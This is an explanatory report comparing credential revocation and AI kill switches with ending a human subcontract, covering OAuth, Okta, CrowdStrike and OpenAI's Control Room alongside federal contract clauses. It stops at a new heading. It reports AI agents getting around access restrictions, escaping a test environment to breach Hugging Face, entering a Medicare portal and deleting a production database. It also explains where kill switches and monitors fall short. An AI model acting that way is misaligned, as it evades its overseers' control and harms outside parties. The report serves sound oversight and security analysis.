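# Cutting off delegated AI agents: credential revocation and kill switches compared with ending a human subcontract

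## What it means to cut off an agent, and the claim that it is instant

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps by calling on other services. It might search a supplier's catalogue, place an order and file the invoice without a person approving each step. Companies now give agents work that once went to an employee or an outside firm. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* reports that KPMG, a professional services firm, put adoption at 53% among large US companies in the second quarter of 2026.

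The client, meaning the person or organisation that ordered the work, will eventually want the agent to stop, perhaps because it has made an error, someone has tampered with its instructions, or the work is over. Stopping it usually means revoking the digital credentials it uses to get into other systems, which vendors describe as instant. Whether this makes an agent faster to drop than a human subcontractor, who has a contract and often a notice period, depends on how permission works and who controls it.

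### How an agent gets permission to act

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes delegation from merely splitting a job into parts. Whoever delegates also hands over authority and responsibility, and someone has to answer for the result. Between people, authority can rest on a letter, a job title or a phone call, but an agent needs something that a machine can check.

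One common arrangement follows OAuth 2.0, an internet standard that Hardt set out in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (2012). Before OAuth, people gave outside applications their password to let them reach their data. They could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. OAuth was designed partly to let people cut off one application at a time.

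Suppose an agent is to order paper from an office supplier. The client signs in at an authorization server, the system that issues and revokes tokens, and approves the agent's request to place orders. The authorization server sends the agent a code as proof of that approval. The agent returns the code together with its own identification, and the authorization server checks both and issues an access token: a string of characters that stands for a particular permission and has a limited life. The agent attaches the token to its order and sends it to the supplier's ordering service. That service is the resource server, the machine that receives the token and decides whether to carry out the request. If the token is valid, the order goes through. At no point does the agent see the client's password. (Hardt calls the application itself "the client", which is confusing in a business setting, where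 the client is the one who ordered the work.)

Once the access token expires, the resource server returns an error. The agent may also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens. The agent sends it to the authorization server, never to the resource server, and receives a new access token. Nobody on the client's side has to do anything, so the agent can keep working long after the first token expires.

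Stopping an agent is awkward because the client withdraws permission at one machine while another machine decides each request. Hardt leaves open how the two communicate. The specification for the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common way of connecting agents to tools, has the same division. The tool's server acts as the resource server, and an authorization server, which may be a separate system, issues the tokens. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that these relationships may cross several systems and organisations, so the issuer of a token and the service that checks it may belong to different companies.

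Many services use a simpler credential called an API key, a secret string that gives access until someone deletes it and usually has no expiry date. The service's provider both issues the key and checks it. Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket told IT Brew that each agent should have its own key, so that the owner can trace runaway charges to the right agent, and that retiring an agent means revoking its key on the provider's platform. Will Pocknell of Insight, an IT company, pointed out that an agent running under Microsoft's Entra identity system may also reach Google's cloud through a trust setting on Google's side, which someone has to remove too. An agent that has been in use for a while may therefore hold credentials from several issuers, each with its own place to revoke them.

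### Four acts that people call cutting off

Revocation withdraws a credential or permission before it expires. Cancellation is a request for an agent or task to stop, which the receiver then has to carry out. Ending a process halts the running program. Ending a contract closes the legal relationship with whoever supplies the agent.

Each of these can happen without the others. For example, a client might pay a vendor for an agent that compiles a weekly report on steel prices from the client's own database.

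- The client revokes the database key and does nothing else. The program keeps running and collects refusals, the report stays on its task list, and the monthly fee falls due.
- The client cancels this week's report. The agent drops it, but the program is still running and the key still opens the database.
- An engineer kills the program. The key works for anyone who has a copy, and a scheduled job may start the program again on Monday.
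- The client ends the contract and nobody touches the systems. Next week's report arrives as usual.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, examine what each step in cutting off an agent proves. An acknowledged cancellation proves that some endpoint accepted or attempted the request. The exit of a process proves only that one program ended, and revoking a token proves only that the issuer no longer honours it. They describe a hypothetical case in which a controller receives all three confirmations and the work still goes through. Before the shutdown, the agent had placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with another provider, and a worker program elsewhere can still turn the reservation into a completed transaction. Queues and reservations are common in business software.

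In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) distinguish removing an agent's technical access from ending its legal authority. They point out that at common law, a principal who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound after revocation to a third party who deals with the agent in good faith and has not heard of the revocation. A client may also want to end the authority but keep the relationship. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that users should be able to dismiss software that acts inside their account without closing the account.

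A kill switch is a control that lets an authorised person or a monitoring system stop an agent, but products with that label do quite different things. JumpCloud's *What is an Agentic Kill Switch?* (2026) describes one that disables the agent's identity and revokes all its access tokens. At Okta, which also sells identity management, the switch is a manual routine that blocks new tokens, while existing ones stay valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. The term has a broader meaning in the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

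### The claim at its strongest

Civic's product documentation page *Revocation and Kill Switch* describes revocation as instant, with "No delay, no grace period". ServiceNow, a large business software company, promises more. *Your company’s AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes its control panel as able to stop "any agent, anywhere in the enterprise, in a single action". At the company's conference in May 2026, an executive responded on stage to a simulated attack by pressing one button, which revoked the agent's permissions and opened an incident report. This rehearsed demonstration is weak evidence of how fast the control works in a real company's systems.

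There is still a serious argument that cutting off an agent can be instant. A client owes its own software no notice period and can stop many agents at once. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) lists the ease of replicating agents among their main differences from human workers, and if a thousand copies act under one identity, one command can withdraw permission from all of them. A contractor's crew may number only a dozen, but someone has to reach each of them. The client also doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. A dismissed subcontractor has to hand back the keys and stop placing orders in the client's name, whereas a service can reject an agent's token whatever the agent does next. Because a machine checks permission at each request, no one has to remember that the arrangement is over.

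Blycha and colleagues offer the most developed scholarly version, a proposed system of registered agents in which revoking one agent's authority invalidates every credential derived from it, including those held by agents further down the chain of delegation. Revocation does not depend, or not wholly, on the agent's cooperation. The system is a design, and they still list empirical validation among their open questions.

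Not everyone agrees that agents are easier to cut off. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls revocation "more difficult than human offboarding" and lists events that can call for it, including a changed prompt, a leaked credential, a corrupted memory and an abnormal pattern of calls. Most of these concern knowing when to revoke, not how fast revocation works once someone has ordered it, so the two positions are less opposed than they look.

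For an agent to be quicker to stop than a human subcontractor in the way the claim suggests, six things have to be true.

1. A human subcontract has no comparably quick stop. The comparison should be with the fastest thing a client can do to a human subcontractor, such as locking the door, and not only with the notice period in the contract.
2. Someone notices the problem and decides to act in time. A kill switch does nothing until a person or a monitor uses it.
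3. Withdrawal takes effect at once. Every resource server has to refuse the next request, which it can do only if the revocation has reached it.
4. Whatever the agent passed on dies with it. Agents hand parts of their task to sub-agents, which need credentials too. A derived credential, one that an issuer granted on the strength of the agent's own, may or may not die with it. An independent credential, which the sub-agent obtained in its own name, is one the client cannot revoke.
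5. Nothing already begun goes on. Every action has a commit point, after which the one who ordered it can no longer withdraw it.
6. The client controls the credentials that matter. This is doubtful for a vendor agent, which another company runs on its own systems to do work for the client. When AI comes embedded in business software, IT Brew notes, it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to press the button.

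If human subcontracts turn out to end quickly, agents have less of an advantage over them but still stop just as fast. If any of the other five premises is false, the agent keeps running for some time after the command to stop, or does its damage before anyone gives the command.

### Time to stop and exposure

Speed is also ambiguous. Time to stop runs from the decision to stop until the last effect of the agent's work. Exposure is the number or value of the actions that the agent completes in that interval. A client cares about time to stop mainly because of exposure, and a faster worker gets more done in the same interval.

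*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that, on tasks both agents and people completed, the agents needed 88.3% less time, which makes them about eight and a half times as fast. An agent with one hour of leftover access can therefore do roughly what takes a person a full working day. At that pace, about 56 agents working in parallel on separate tasks can do in one minute what one person does in eight hours. A client that takes a minute to stop those agents is exposed to about as much unwanted work as one that takes a full working day to stop a human subcontractor.

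In the same study, the agents took 96.4% fewer separate actions than the people did, so counting individual steps would make them look less dangerous per minute than humans. Finished orders, payments and deletions are better units, though those that can be undone matter less. Tomašev and colleagues class a financial trade, a deleted database and an email to an outsider as irreversible, and a drafted email as reversible. One unwanted trade may therefore do more harm than a thousand unwanted drafts.

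Time to stop and exposure sometimes both fail to capture the harm. Lichtenberg reports that Bill McDermott, ServiceNow's chief executive, told his conference about an agent that deleted a company's production database and every backup in nine seconds. McDermott told the story to sell a kill switch, but a switch that waits for a person would hardly have helped, because the deletion was probably over before anyone would have decided to stop it. Both measures start at that decision, when nothing was left to delete, so both would be zero despite the loss of the database.

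### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a client decides at 10:00 to cut off its purchasing agent. The agent holds an access token that expires at 10:40 and an API key at a cloud service. It has also engaged a vendor agent, which has its own key at a freight broker. A bank accepted a payment order from the purchasing agent at 09:59, and the payment settles at 10:05.

| In play at 10:00 | Who holds it | Who issued or accepted it | Fixed time |
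|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | Purchasing agent | Authorization server | Expires at 10:40 |
| API key | Purchasing agent | Cloud service | None |
| Key at the freight broker | Vendor agent | Freight broker | None |
| Payment order | Bank | Bank, at 09:59 | Settles at 10:05 |

The client can revoke the access token at the authorization server and delete the API key on the cloud service's platform, but that already takes two commands on two organisations' systems. The vendor agent, not the purchasing agent, holds the freight broker's key. The payment order is not a credential, and it settles five minutes after the client's decision unless someone can still recall it.

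## How a human subcontract is ended, and how fast each part happens

Ending a subcontract with a person or a firm involves four events, each with its own timing. The client orders the work to stop, someone removes the subcontractor's access to buildings and computers, the contract legally ends, and the two sides settle what the client owes and hand over property and unfinished work. A 30-day notice period measures only the time until the contract legally ends, so it isn't comparable to the seconds it takes to revoke a token, which removes access.

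Private contracts differ, and outsiders seldom see them, but the US government publishes the clauses it uses in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for purchases by federal agencies. In these clauses the government is the client, and an official called the contracting officer acts for it. The firm it hires, which the FAR calls the contractor, corresponds to the human subcontractor.

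### The order to stop

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order* (2026), the contracting officer can order the contractor in writing, at any time and with no notice period, to stop all or part of the work. The contractor must comply immediately on receiving the order and take all reasonable steps to limit the cost of standing idle.

How quickly a contractor stops depends on how soon the order arrives and how long the firm takes to pass it on to its workers. A firm with one office can probably stop within minutes, while a firm with crews on several sites has to reach each of them. The clause requires contractors to stop, but it doesn't show how fast they actually do.

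A stop-work order lasts 90 days, or less if the contract sets a shorter period. The Federal Acquisition Regulation advises contracting officers to discuss the order with the contractor promptly after issuing it, and to change it if the discussion shows a need. Before the order expires, the contracting officer must cancel it or terminate the work, unless the two sides agree on an extension. If the period expires without a decision, the contractor must resume work, whereas an agent loses access when its access token expires, unless it holds a refresh token.

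If a pause makes the job longer or more expensive, the contractor can claim a later delivery date or a higher price, normally within 30 days after the pause ends.

### The legal end

A stop-work order leaves the contract in force. To end the contract, the government can use a termination for convenience, which requires no fault on the contractor's part. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.249-2 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2026), the contracting officer only has to determine that termination is in the government's interest and deliver a notice stating how much of the work ends and when. The clause sets no minimum notice period, so it does not rule out termination on the day the notice is delivered.

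Once the notice arrives, the contractor has three immediate duties that bear on speed:

- stop the work that the notice covers
- place no further subcontracts or orders, except those needed for any part of the contract that continues
- terminate existing subcontracts as far as they relate to the terminated work.

The contractor has to do all this even if the two sides have not agreed on the money.

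The contractor must terminate the subcontracts below it, so the order passes down the chain without the government needing to know who the contractor hired. But the clause that requires this binds only the firm that signed it. The contractor's right to end a supplier's work comes from its contract with that supplier. If that contract requires 30 days' notice, the contractor has to give the notice, negotiate or risk a claim for breach. Agents that pass work to sub-agents form a similar chain, but ending their work involves credentials as well as contracts.

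Ending a contract because the contractor has failed can take longer than ending it without cause. In a termination for default, the contracting officer may first send a cure notice, which gives the contractor at least 10 days to fix the problem. If the delivery schedule leaves too little time for that, the officer can send a show-cause notice, which can give the contractor 10 days after receipt to explain the failure. The government can halt the work first with a stop-work order, which can lead to either kind of termination.

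### Settlement and handover

When the government ends a contract under the convenience clause, it owes the contractor the price of finished goods it has accepted, the contractor's costs on the terminated work, a fair profit on the work done, and the reasonable costs of settling up. The total, excluding settlement costs, cannot exceed the contract price. A contractor that would have lost money on the whole job gets no profit, and the government reduces the payment to reflect the loss.

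Suppose a contract is worth $100,000 and the contractor has spent $40,000 but finished nothing when the notice arrives. If the contracting officer allows a 10% profit on that spending, and paperwork and storage cost $3,000, the contractor is owed $47,000, less any advances. A client that switches off its own software owes the software no comparable payment.

Settling the bill is slow. The contractor has 120 days from the effective date of termination to list leftover materials and unfinished goods, and up to a year to submit its settlement proposal. Both deadlines can be extended. The contractor must also hand over parts, plans and completed work as the contracting officer directs. It must keep its records for three years after the final settlement, so its obligations can last more than four years after work stops.

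### What the rewriting of the federal rules changes

The US government is rewriting the whole FAR under an April 2025 executive order. Agencies first adopted model texts as temporary departures from the official rules, and formal rulemaking followed. Almost all federal agencies have adopted the model texts, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

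The revised Part 42, which covers contract administration, keeps stop-work orders. The Department of Energy's *RFO Part 42 and 52 Model Text* (2026) lists them under section 42.1003, while the official rules list them under 42.1303. In its *Class Deviation* (2026), the Department of Defense told its contracting officers to use the revised part from 16 March 2026, so new contracts may carry wording that differs from the official clause.

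The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), a rule proposed on 23 June 2026, would keep the duties to stop work, place no further orders and terminate lower subcontracts, with little change to their wording beyond replacing "shall" with "must". It would cut the deadline for the inventory list from 120 days to 60, and the deadline for the settlement proposal from a year to 90 days. The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the rules, justifies the shorter deadlines by citing delays caused by the existing ones.

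Lawyers writing for Inside Government Contracts doubt that 90 days will be enough. Contractors would have to supply as much information as before, including every subcontractor's costs, and a large programme may have several tiers of subcontractors. The recommended deadline for subcontractors to submit proposals would fall from six months to 30 days. The lawyers expect some contractors to settle with subcontractors too early, or to file estimates that later cause disputes. Their objection, like the Council's complaint, concerns the accounts rather than the speed of the order to stop.

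The federal model is limited evidence about subcontracts in general. A contract can provide for an immediate stop and a same-day end, but a small business may not have agreed to such terms with its bookkeeper. Even within the government, the same lawyers note, a separate part of the FAR governs terminations of contracts for commercial products and services.

### Exits that are slow on purpose

Some rules require a slower exit because an abrupt one would do harm. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires them to be able to end contracts with technology suppliers in certain circumstances, such as a significant breach by the supplier. It also requires an exit strategy for services that support critical or important functions.

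The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, failing to meet its regulatory duties or harming its service to customers. It must document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. For the same critical services, Article 30 requires the contract to include an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service. The regulation does not set the length of that period in days.

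If a bank lost confidence in its payments software supplier and switched the software off immediately, its customers' payments would stop. DORA requires the bank to prepare a replacement, so the contract may not legally end until months after the bank decides to leave. The bank may still need to shut off a compromised account at once, and an exit plan for the whole service doesn't prevent that.

DORA may also make it slower to end a contract for software than one with a person. It covers technology services, so its exit rules would probably apply to an agent that a vendor supplies for a critical function at a bank. They would not apply to a human consultant who advises the same bank on office furniture.

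### Removing a person's access

Neither federal clause covers passwords or door passes. For those, a client can follow security standards such as SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies and many companies use it.

When someone's employment ends, control PS-4 requires the organisation to disable their access to its systems, revoke their credentials and recover security-related property such as keys and identity cards. The organisation must also keep its own access to information that the person controlled, such as a supplier list that only their account could open.

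PS-4 requires an organisation to disable access within a set time, but lets it choose that time. One employer may choose an hour and another a week, and both can comply. Compliance is therefore not evidence that access is removed quickly.

PS-7 covers external staff, including those of contractors. It requires the supplier to tell the client when someone who holds the client's credentials or badges moves to other work or leaves, again within a time that the client sets. A client that ends a subcontract itself knows at once whose access to remove, but it may not know that a subcontractor's employee has resigned until the subcontractor reports it. The account stays open until then, and a faster revocation command would not shorten the delay, because the client does not yet know that it needs to send one.

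The time it takes to end physical access varies more. A guard or an administrator can block an electronic door pass from a desk, but a metal key works until the holder returns it or someone changes the lock.

### Comparing access with access and contract with contract

A human subcontractor who signs in to the client's purchasing system has an account there, often managed by the same identity system that handles agents. An administrator can disable the account without asking the subcontractor. If the subcontractor's software and the agent both hold access tokens from the same authorization server, revocation is subject to the same delay between the command and the last accepted request.

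Therefore, if Civic can revoke an agent's credentials instantly, as it promises, an equivalent system could revoke a person's credentials just as fast. Agents appear faster to cut off only when someone compares an agent's credentials with a person's contract.

An agent that the client runs itself is contractually easier to end than a human subcontract, because the client owes the agent no notice or settlement. The client probably still has a contract with the company whose model the agent uses, though. If a vendor supplies the agent, the client also has a contract with that vendor, which may have its own notice period and fees. Revoking a database key does not end that contract, so a fair comparison is between the vendor's contract and the human subcontractor's.

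The slow parts of ending a human subcontract, such as a notice period or a year of settlement, also matter less to safety than their length suggests. A subcontractor who has stopped work and lost all access still costs money during that time but can't place orders. The client's exposure depends almost entirely on how quickly it can order work to stop and remove access. A client that controls the accounts and has a clause allowing an immediate stop can do both at a speed comparable to cutting off an AI agent.

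When subcontractors work from their own premises with their own tools, the client has little access to remove and must rely on the order to stop work. A translator who already has the manuscript needs nothing further from the client's systems, and a builder may own the van, the ladder and the account at the timber yard. A client is in a similar position when a vendor's agent runs on someone else's systems.

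### What a person does with an order to stop

A person can work out what an order to stop covers, including things the client forgot to mention. An electrician told to drop a building job will normally make an exposed live wire safe before leaving. The federal clauses rely on this judgement. A contractor under a stop-work order must find reasonable ways to limit costs. After a termination, it must take whatever steps are necessary to protect government property in its possession, and nobody could list all of those steps in advance.

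People can also pass on the order to stop. A buyer who has asked a freight firm to collect goods on Thursday knows that the collection is no longer needed and whom to call to cancel it.

An AI agent may be able to do some of this if it receives an instruction, since a language model can read one and draw conclusions from it. Revocation alone only causes the agent's requests to be refused, and without credentials the agent may no longer be able to cancel an order or release a reservation, even if its instructions call for it. An engineer can build in a shutdown routine that runs before the credentials are revoked, but this leaves them active a little longer.

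NIST's guidance on PS-4 notes that organisations sometimes consider disabling an account before telling the person about the dismissal. This makes sense when they fear sabotage, but, as with an AI agent, the person then can't use the account to tidy up. A client that trusts the subcontractor may prefer to give the order to stop work first and remove access an hour later.

A subcontractor who is told to stop may ignore the order, finish "just this one delivery" or insist that the client has no right to stop the work. The federal termination clause deals with part of this problem by requiring the contractor to stop even while appealing against the contracting officer's decision on the amount due. But a contractor who breaks that legal duty still has to be sued or persuaded, whereas a service can reject an agent's revoked token without a court or the agent's agreement.

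People also remember information and keep copies of it. Disabling an account does not retrieve a price list that someone printed last month, and some contracts require people to keep copies. Federal contractors, for example, must keep cost records for three years. Software may also leave copies in logs or other companies' databases, and cutting off its access does not retrieve them.

### The invented case with a human buyer

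Suppose the client in the invented case had hired a freelance buyer instead of running a purchasing agent. She works from her own office under a private contract that borrows the two federal clauses. Her purchasing software has the same access token and API key as the agent, and the bank holds the same payment order. In place of the vendor agent, she has hired a freight firm, which has its own key at the freight broker.

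At 10:00 the client decides to stop the work. It revokes the subcontractor's token, deletes her API key and emails her a stop-work order. She is on the phone to a supplier and reads the email at 10:20. The client sends a termination notice the next morning, effective that day.

| Clock | Starts | Stops | What decides the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to stop | 10:00 | 10:20 | When she reads the order and whether she obeys |
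| Access | 10:00 | When both services refuse her requests | The same systems as for the purchasing agent |
| Legal end | 10:00 | The next day | The date in the termination notice |
| Settlement and handover | The next day | After her settlement proposal, due within a year | Accounts, leftover goods and any dispute |

The subcontractor's access ends no later than the agent's would, because the client gives the same two commands to the same two organisations. The pending payment is the same in both cases.

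The main difference is the 20 minutes before she reads the email. During that time she can still order in the client's name by telephone, which no token controls. Under the common-law rule that Blycha and colleagues describe, the supplier may be able to hold the client to such an order. However, at the speeds reported in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, an agent would do her 20 minutes of work in about two minutes and 20 seconds.

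At 10:20 she stops, calls the freight firm to end its work and tells the client about anything she ordered by telephone. Neither she nor the client can revoke the freight firm's key at the broker, but her contract requires her to end the freight firm's job.

The result depends heavily on the assumed twenty minutes. If she worked until 17:00 without opening her email, she could keep ordering by telephone for seven hours. A call from the client would reach her sooner, though the federal clause requires a written order to stop work.

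## What a kill switch stops, and how long it takes before someone uses it

The comparison between the purchasing agent and the freelance buyer started at 10:00, when the client decided to stop. By then something had gone wrong, and someone had noticed it, traced it to the right agent and judged it serious enough to act on. A kill switch affects only what happens after that decision, and the size of that effect depends on which part of the agent it cuts off.

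### Five things a switch can cut

The language model in an agent chooses each step, and an ordinary program carries it out with the agent's credentials. If a client shuts off only one of these, the others can keep working.

| What the switch cuts | What stops | What can go on |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | New decisions by the model | The program, its credentials and any steps that don't need the model |
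| The running process | The program on that machine | Credentials, copies on other machines, scheduled restarts |
| Credentials | Requests that depend on them, once the services refuse them | The program, the model and anything the agent can reach with another credential |
| Network access | Traffic through the company's network | Work on local files, and copies running elsewhere |
| The ability to relaunch | New starts on the machines that the block covers | The copy already running, and launches on other machines |

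Cutting the model's output prevents the agent from making new decisions, but models often write scripts for the program to run, and a script that has started no longer needs the model. Suppose the purchasing agent's model has written a script that places 200 orders, one every few seconds. If the script is already running when the output is cut, the orders continue. Ending the process would stop the script on that machine, and revoking the credential it uses would stop it on any machine, once the supplier's service refuses the credential.

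A kill switch should block the agent from relaunching because many companies run a supervisor program that restarts software after a crash. Unless someone changes its settings, the supervisor may treat a deliberate stop as a crash and restart the agent.

### Three controls compared

Okta's kill switch works on credentials. In June 2026, according to Okta's support instructions, an administrator who wanted to block new tokens had to manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the associated authorization server. Revoking existing tokens took a further step. Disabling the authorization server would presumably also cut off any other applications that use it.

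On 3 November 2026 CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, launched an AI Kill Switch that stops an agent from executing, removes its access to the customer's network and keeps it from starting again on the machines an administrator selects. At launch, the stop worked only at a gateway, a central point through which the customer routes its AI traffic, although CrowdStrike advertises it as terminating an agent "where it runs". Termination on the endpoint, the laptop or server where the program runs, was to follow "soon", and DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* also describes it as the next step.

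The gap matters for an agent that doesn't need the gateway. In a second announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) criticises tools that only watch network traffic because they miss an agent that uses a model stored on its own machine. A stop at the gateway would probably miss such an agent too, although losing network access would still keep it away from the company's other systems. CrowdStrike's description of the switch doesn't include revoking tokens or API keys, so a copy of the agent outside the company's network could go on using them.

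OpenAI's Control Room, introduced in November 2026 for the company's own research systems, cuts off a research job's access to model output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Control Room gives each job, such as a training run or an evaluation, a unique ID. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine then checks whether Control Room still authorises the job. After a stop order, the engine refuses further requests.

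The kill switch doesn't depend on the job's own code. OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers' code is scattered and changes often, while the engines are fewer and more uniform. This placement also partly addresses IT Brew's concern that an agent able to escape its limits might turn off its own kill switch. An agent that controlled only its own job couldn't disable the switch, because the switch isn't there, but one that broke into the engines or Control Room might be able to.

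News reports say that Control Room stops a job "within 35 seconds". NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as giving this as the maximum time between receiving the order and when the job can make no further progress, so many jobs may stop sooner. The delay comes from a cache, which stores recent answers so that the system doesn't have to check every request afresh. For a few seconds, an engine may rely on a stored "yes" that is out of date. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

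CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says that OpenAI has disclosed no independent results on how the system performs under different conditions, and that the research process may keep running after a stop, but without new model output. Control Room also doesn't cover the systems that serve OpenAI's customers. Raj reports that those have separate ways of taking down a model. A company whose purchasing agent uses an OpenAI model therefore can't assume that the agent would stop in 35 seconds.

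### The time before the order

Control Room's 35 seconds begin when it receives an order, so they exclude any delay before it. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around the restrictions on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But staff didn't shut down the run by hand until around two and a half hours later, NDTV reports.

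Noticing the problem and getting a person to look at it took at most 18 minutes, so most of the delay came afterwards. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, there was confusion "around whether it should have been stopped". The responders may have read the lack of an automatic stop as a sign that the run was permissible. It is unclear how much of the delay was confusion and how much was shutting the run down, which is the only part a faster switch would shorten.

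OpenAI had set out a stricter timetable the month before in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up concerning activity. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both periods were used in full, the activity would run for an hour before anyone ordered a pause, and Control Room's worst case would add about 1% to that. If the rule covered the September alert, the responders took roughly five times as long as it allows.

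The rule is useful because it settles in advance what happens when a team can't tell whether an alert is genuine. Without it, the team has a reason to keep investigating while the agent keeps working.

These times come from a company with specialised monitoring and staff on call. Detection took longer at Meta in March 2026, where an internal agent exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026, *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*).

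It can also take weeks for people to find out what an agent has done. SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) that an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI found out in August, at least 44 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The agent may have stopped using the portal long before August, so these figures measure how long people took to find out, not how long the agent was active.

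The Australian government had not given that agent any work and had no kill switch for it. It could have blocked the agent's access to its own portal, but only if it had noticed the intrusion or OpenAI had told it sooner.

### Finding the right agent

Even a client that knows something is wrong may not know which agent to stop. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company Mitiga, told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time" (*CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*). If a client discovers 300 duplicate orders, all from an account that 12 agents share, it can stop all 12 and halt a lot of legitimate work, or search the logs while the orders continue.

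Separate identities shorten the search, just as separate API keys make runaway charges easier to trace. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, told IT Brew that he recommends listing all the agents a company uses and dividing them into small groups, so that staff can revoke access for one without affecting the rest. Similarly, Control Room's job IDs let a monitor order one job to stop without knowing which machines it runs on.

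This works less well when the evidence is spread across companies. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents verify new customers' identities, pull their credit histories and flag compliance risks. Recording every step would be expensive, and the bank would still lack data that other firms hold and don't share. It might see that a customer's file is wrong but not be able to tell whether its own agent or an outside service introduced the error.

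Monitoring costs money even within one company. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the models it monitors. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's figure that real-time checks on model output can add more than 20% to the cost of running a model. A small firm with one purchasing agent is unlikely to have comparable monitoring, and may learn of a problem only when an invoice arrives.

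Late detection also does more damage as agents get more power to act. The share of agents' tools that directly edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen.

Some misbehaviour leaves little evidence for a monitor to find. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor when it states in its written reasoning that it intends to cheat. Partly for this reason, OpenAI doesn't rely on monitoring alone. It also trains its most advanced models without live internet access, which limits what they can do before anyone notices a problem.

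### Automatic stops and false alarms

Letting software trigger the switch saves time, but only some products allow it. Okta's switch had no automatic trigger in June 2026, although the company planned to add some. It advised customers who needed a near-real-time response to set up alerts in their security monitoring and keep written instructions for staff. CrowdStrike's switch also needs an authorised administrator. Trust3 AI sells one that can trigger automatically when an agent's security score drops below a set threshold, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. In Control Room, both researchers and monitoring systems can order a stop.

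Automatic stops interrupt legitimate work when the alarm is false, and false alarms can easily outnumber real ones because most agents behave properly most of the time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day, of which one goes wrong. Its monitor catches 99% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. On an average day it will stop about ten good sessions and one bad one, so about ten out of eleven stops will be mistakes.

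If each false stop costs $50 in delayed work, the ten mistakes cost $500. Automatic stopping is then worthwhile if it prevents over $500 more damage in the one bad session than waiting for a person would. That is probably true for an agent that makes payments, but probably not for one that drafts internal memos, where a person could review the alert first.

Passing every alert to a person can also fail, because a tired reviewer may dismiss the one alert that matters. Srikumar and Nguyen compare the problem with ordinary cybersecurity, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of those who work in security operations centres report burnout.

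OpenAI paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after the model showed failures that earlier tests had missed, and it added new monitoring before restoring limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews a session as a whole instead of one action at a time. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

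A pause of this kind makes a false alarm much less disruptive, because the session can resume where it stopped. The software pauses the session quickly, and the person can then take longer to decide whether it should continue. Pausing suits work that can wait, such as ordering paper, better than work that can't, such as answering emergency calls. It also relies on the user's judgement, and a user who wants the task finished may press "continue" too readily.

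There is little public evidence on how well automatic detection works. OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying recorded activity from the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI knew about this incident when it built the safeguards, so the replay was an easier test than a new kind of misbehaviour would be. The replay also doesn't measure how many false alarms the same settings would produce in normal use, and CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published that figure.

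Even an automatic switch can be too slow. The deletion McDermott described took nine seconds, while Control Room may need 35. To prevent damage that happens this fast, the client has to block the action beforehand, for instance by never giving the agent permission to delete backups.

Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular suggested to IT Brew that credentials should expire after a fixed time, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". Expiry limits how long a fault can last even if nobody notices it, but it also interrupts agents that are working properly unless someone renews their access.

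### Who may press the switch

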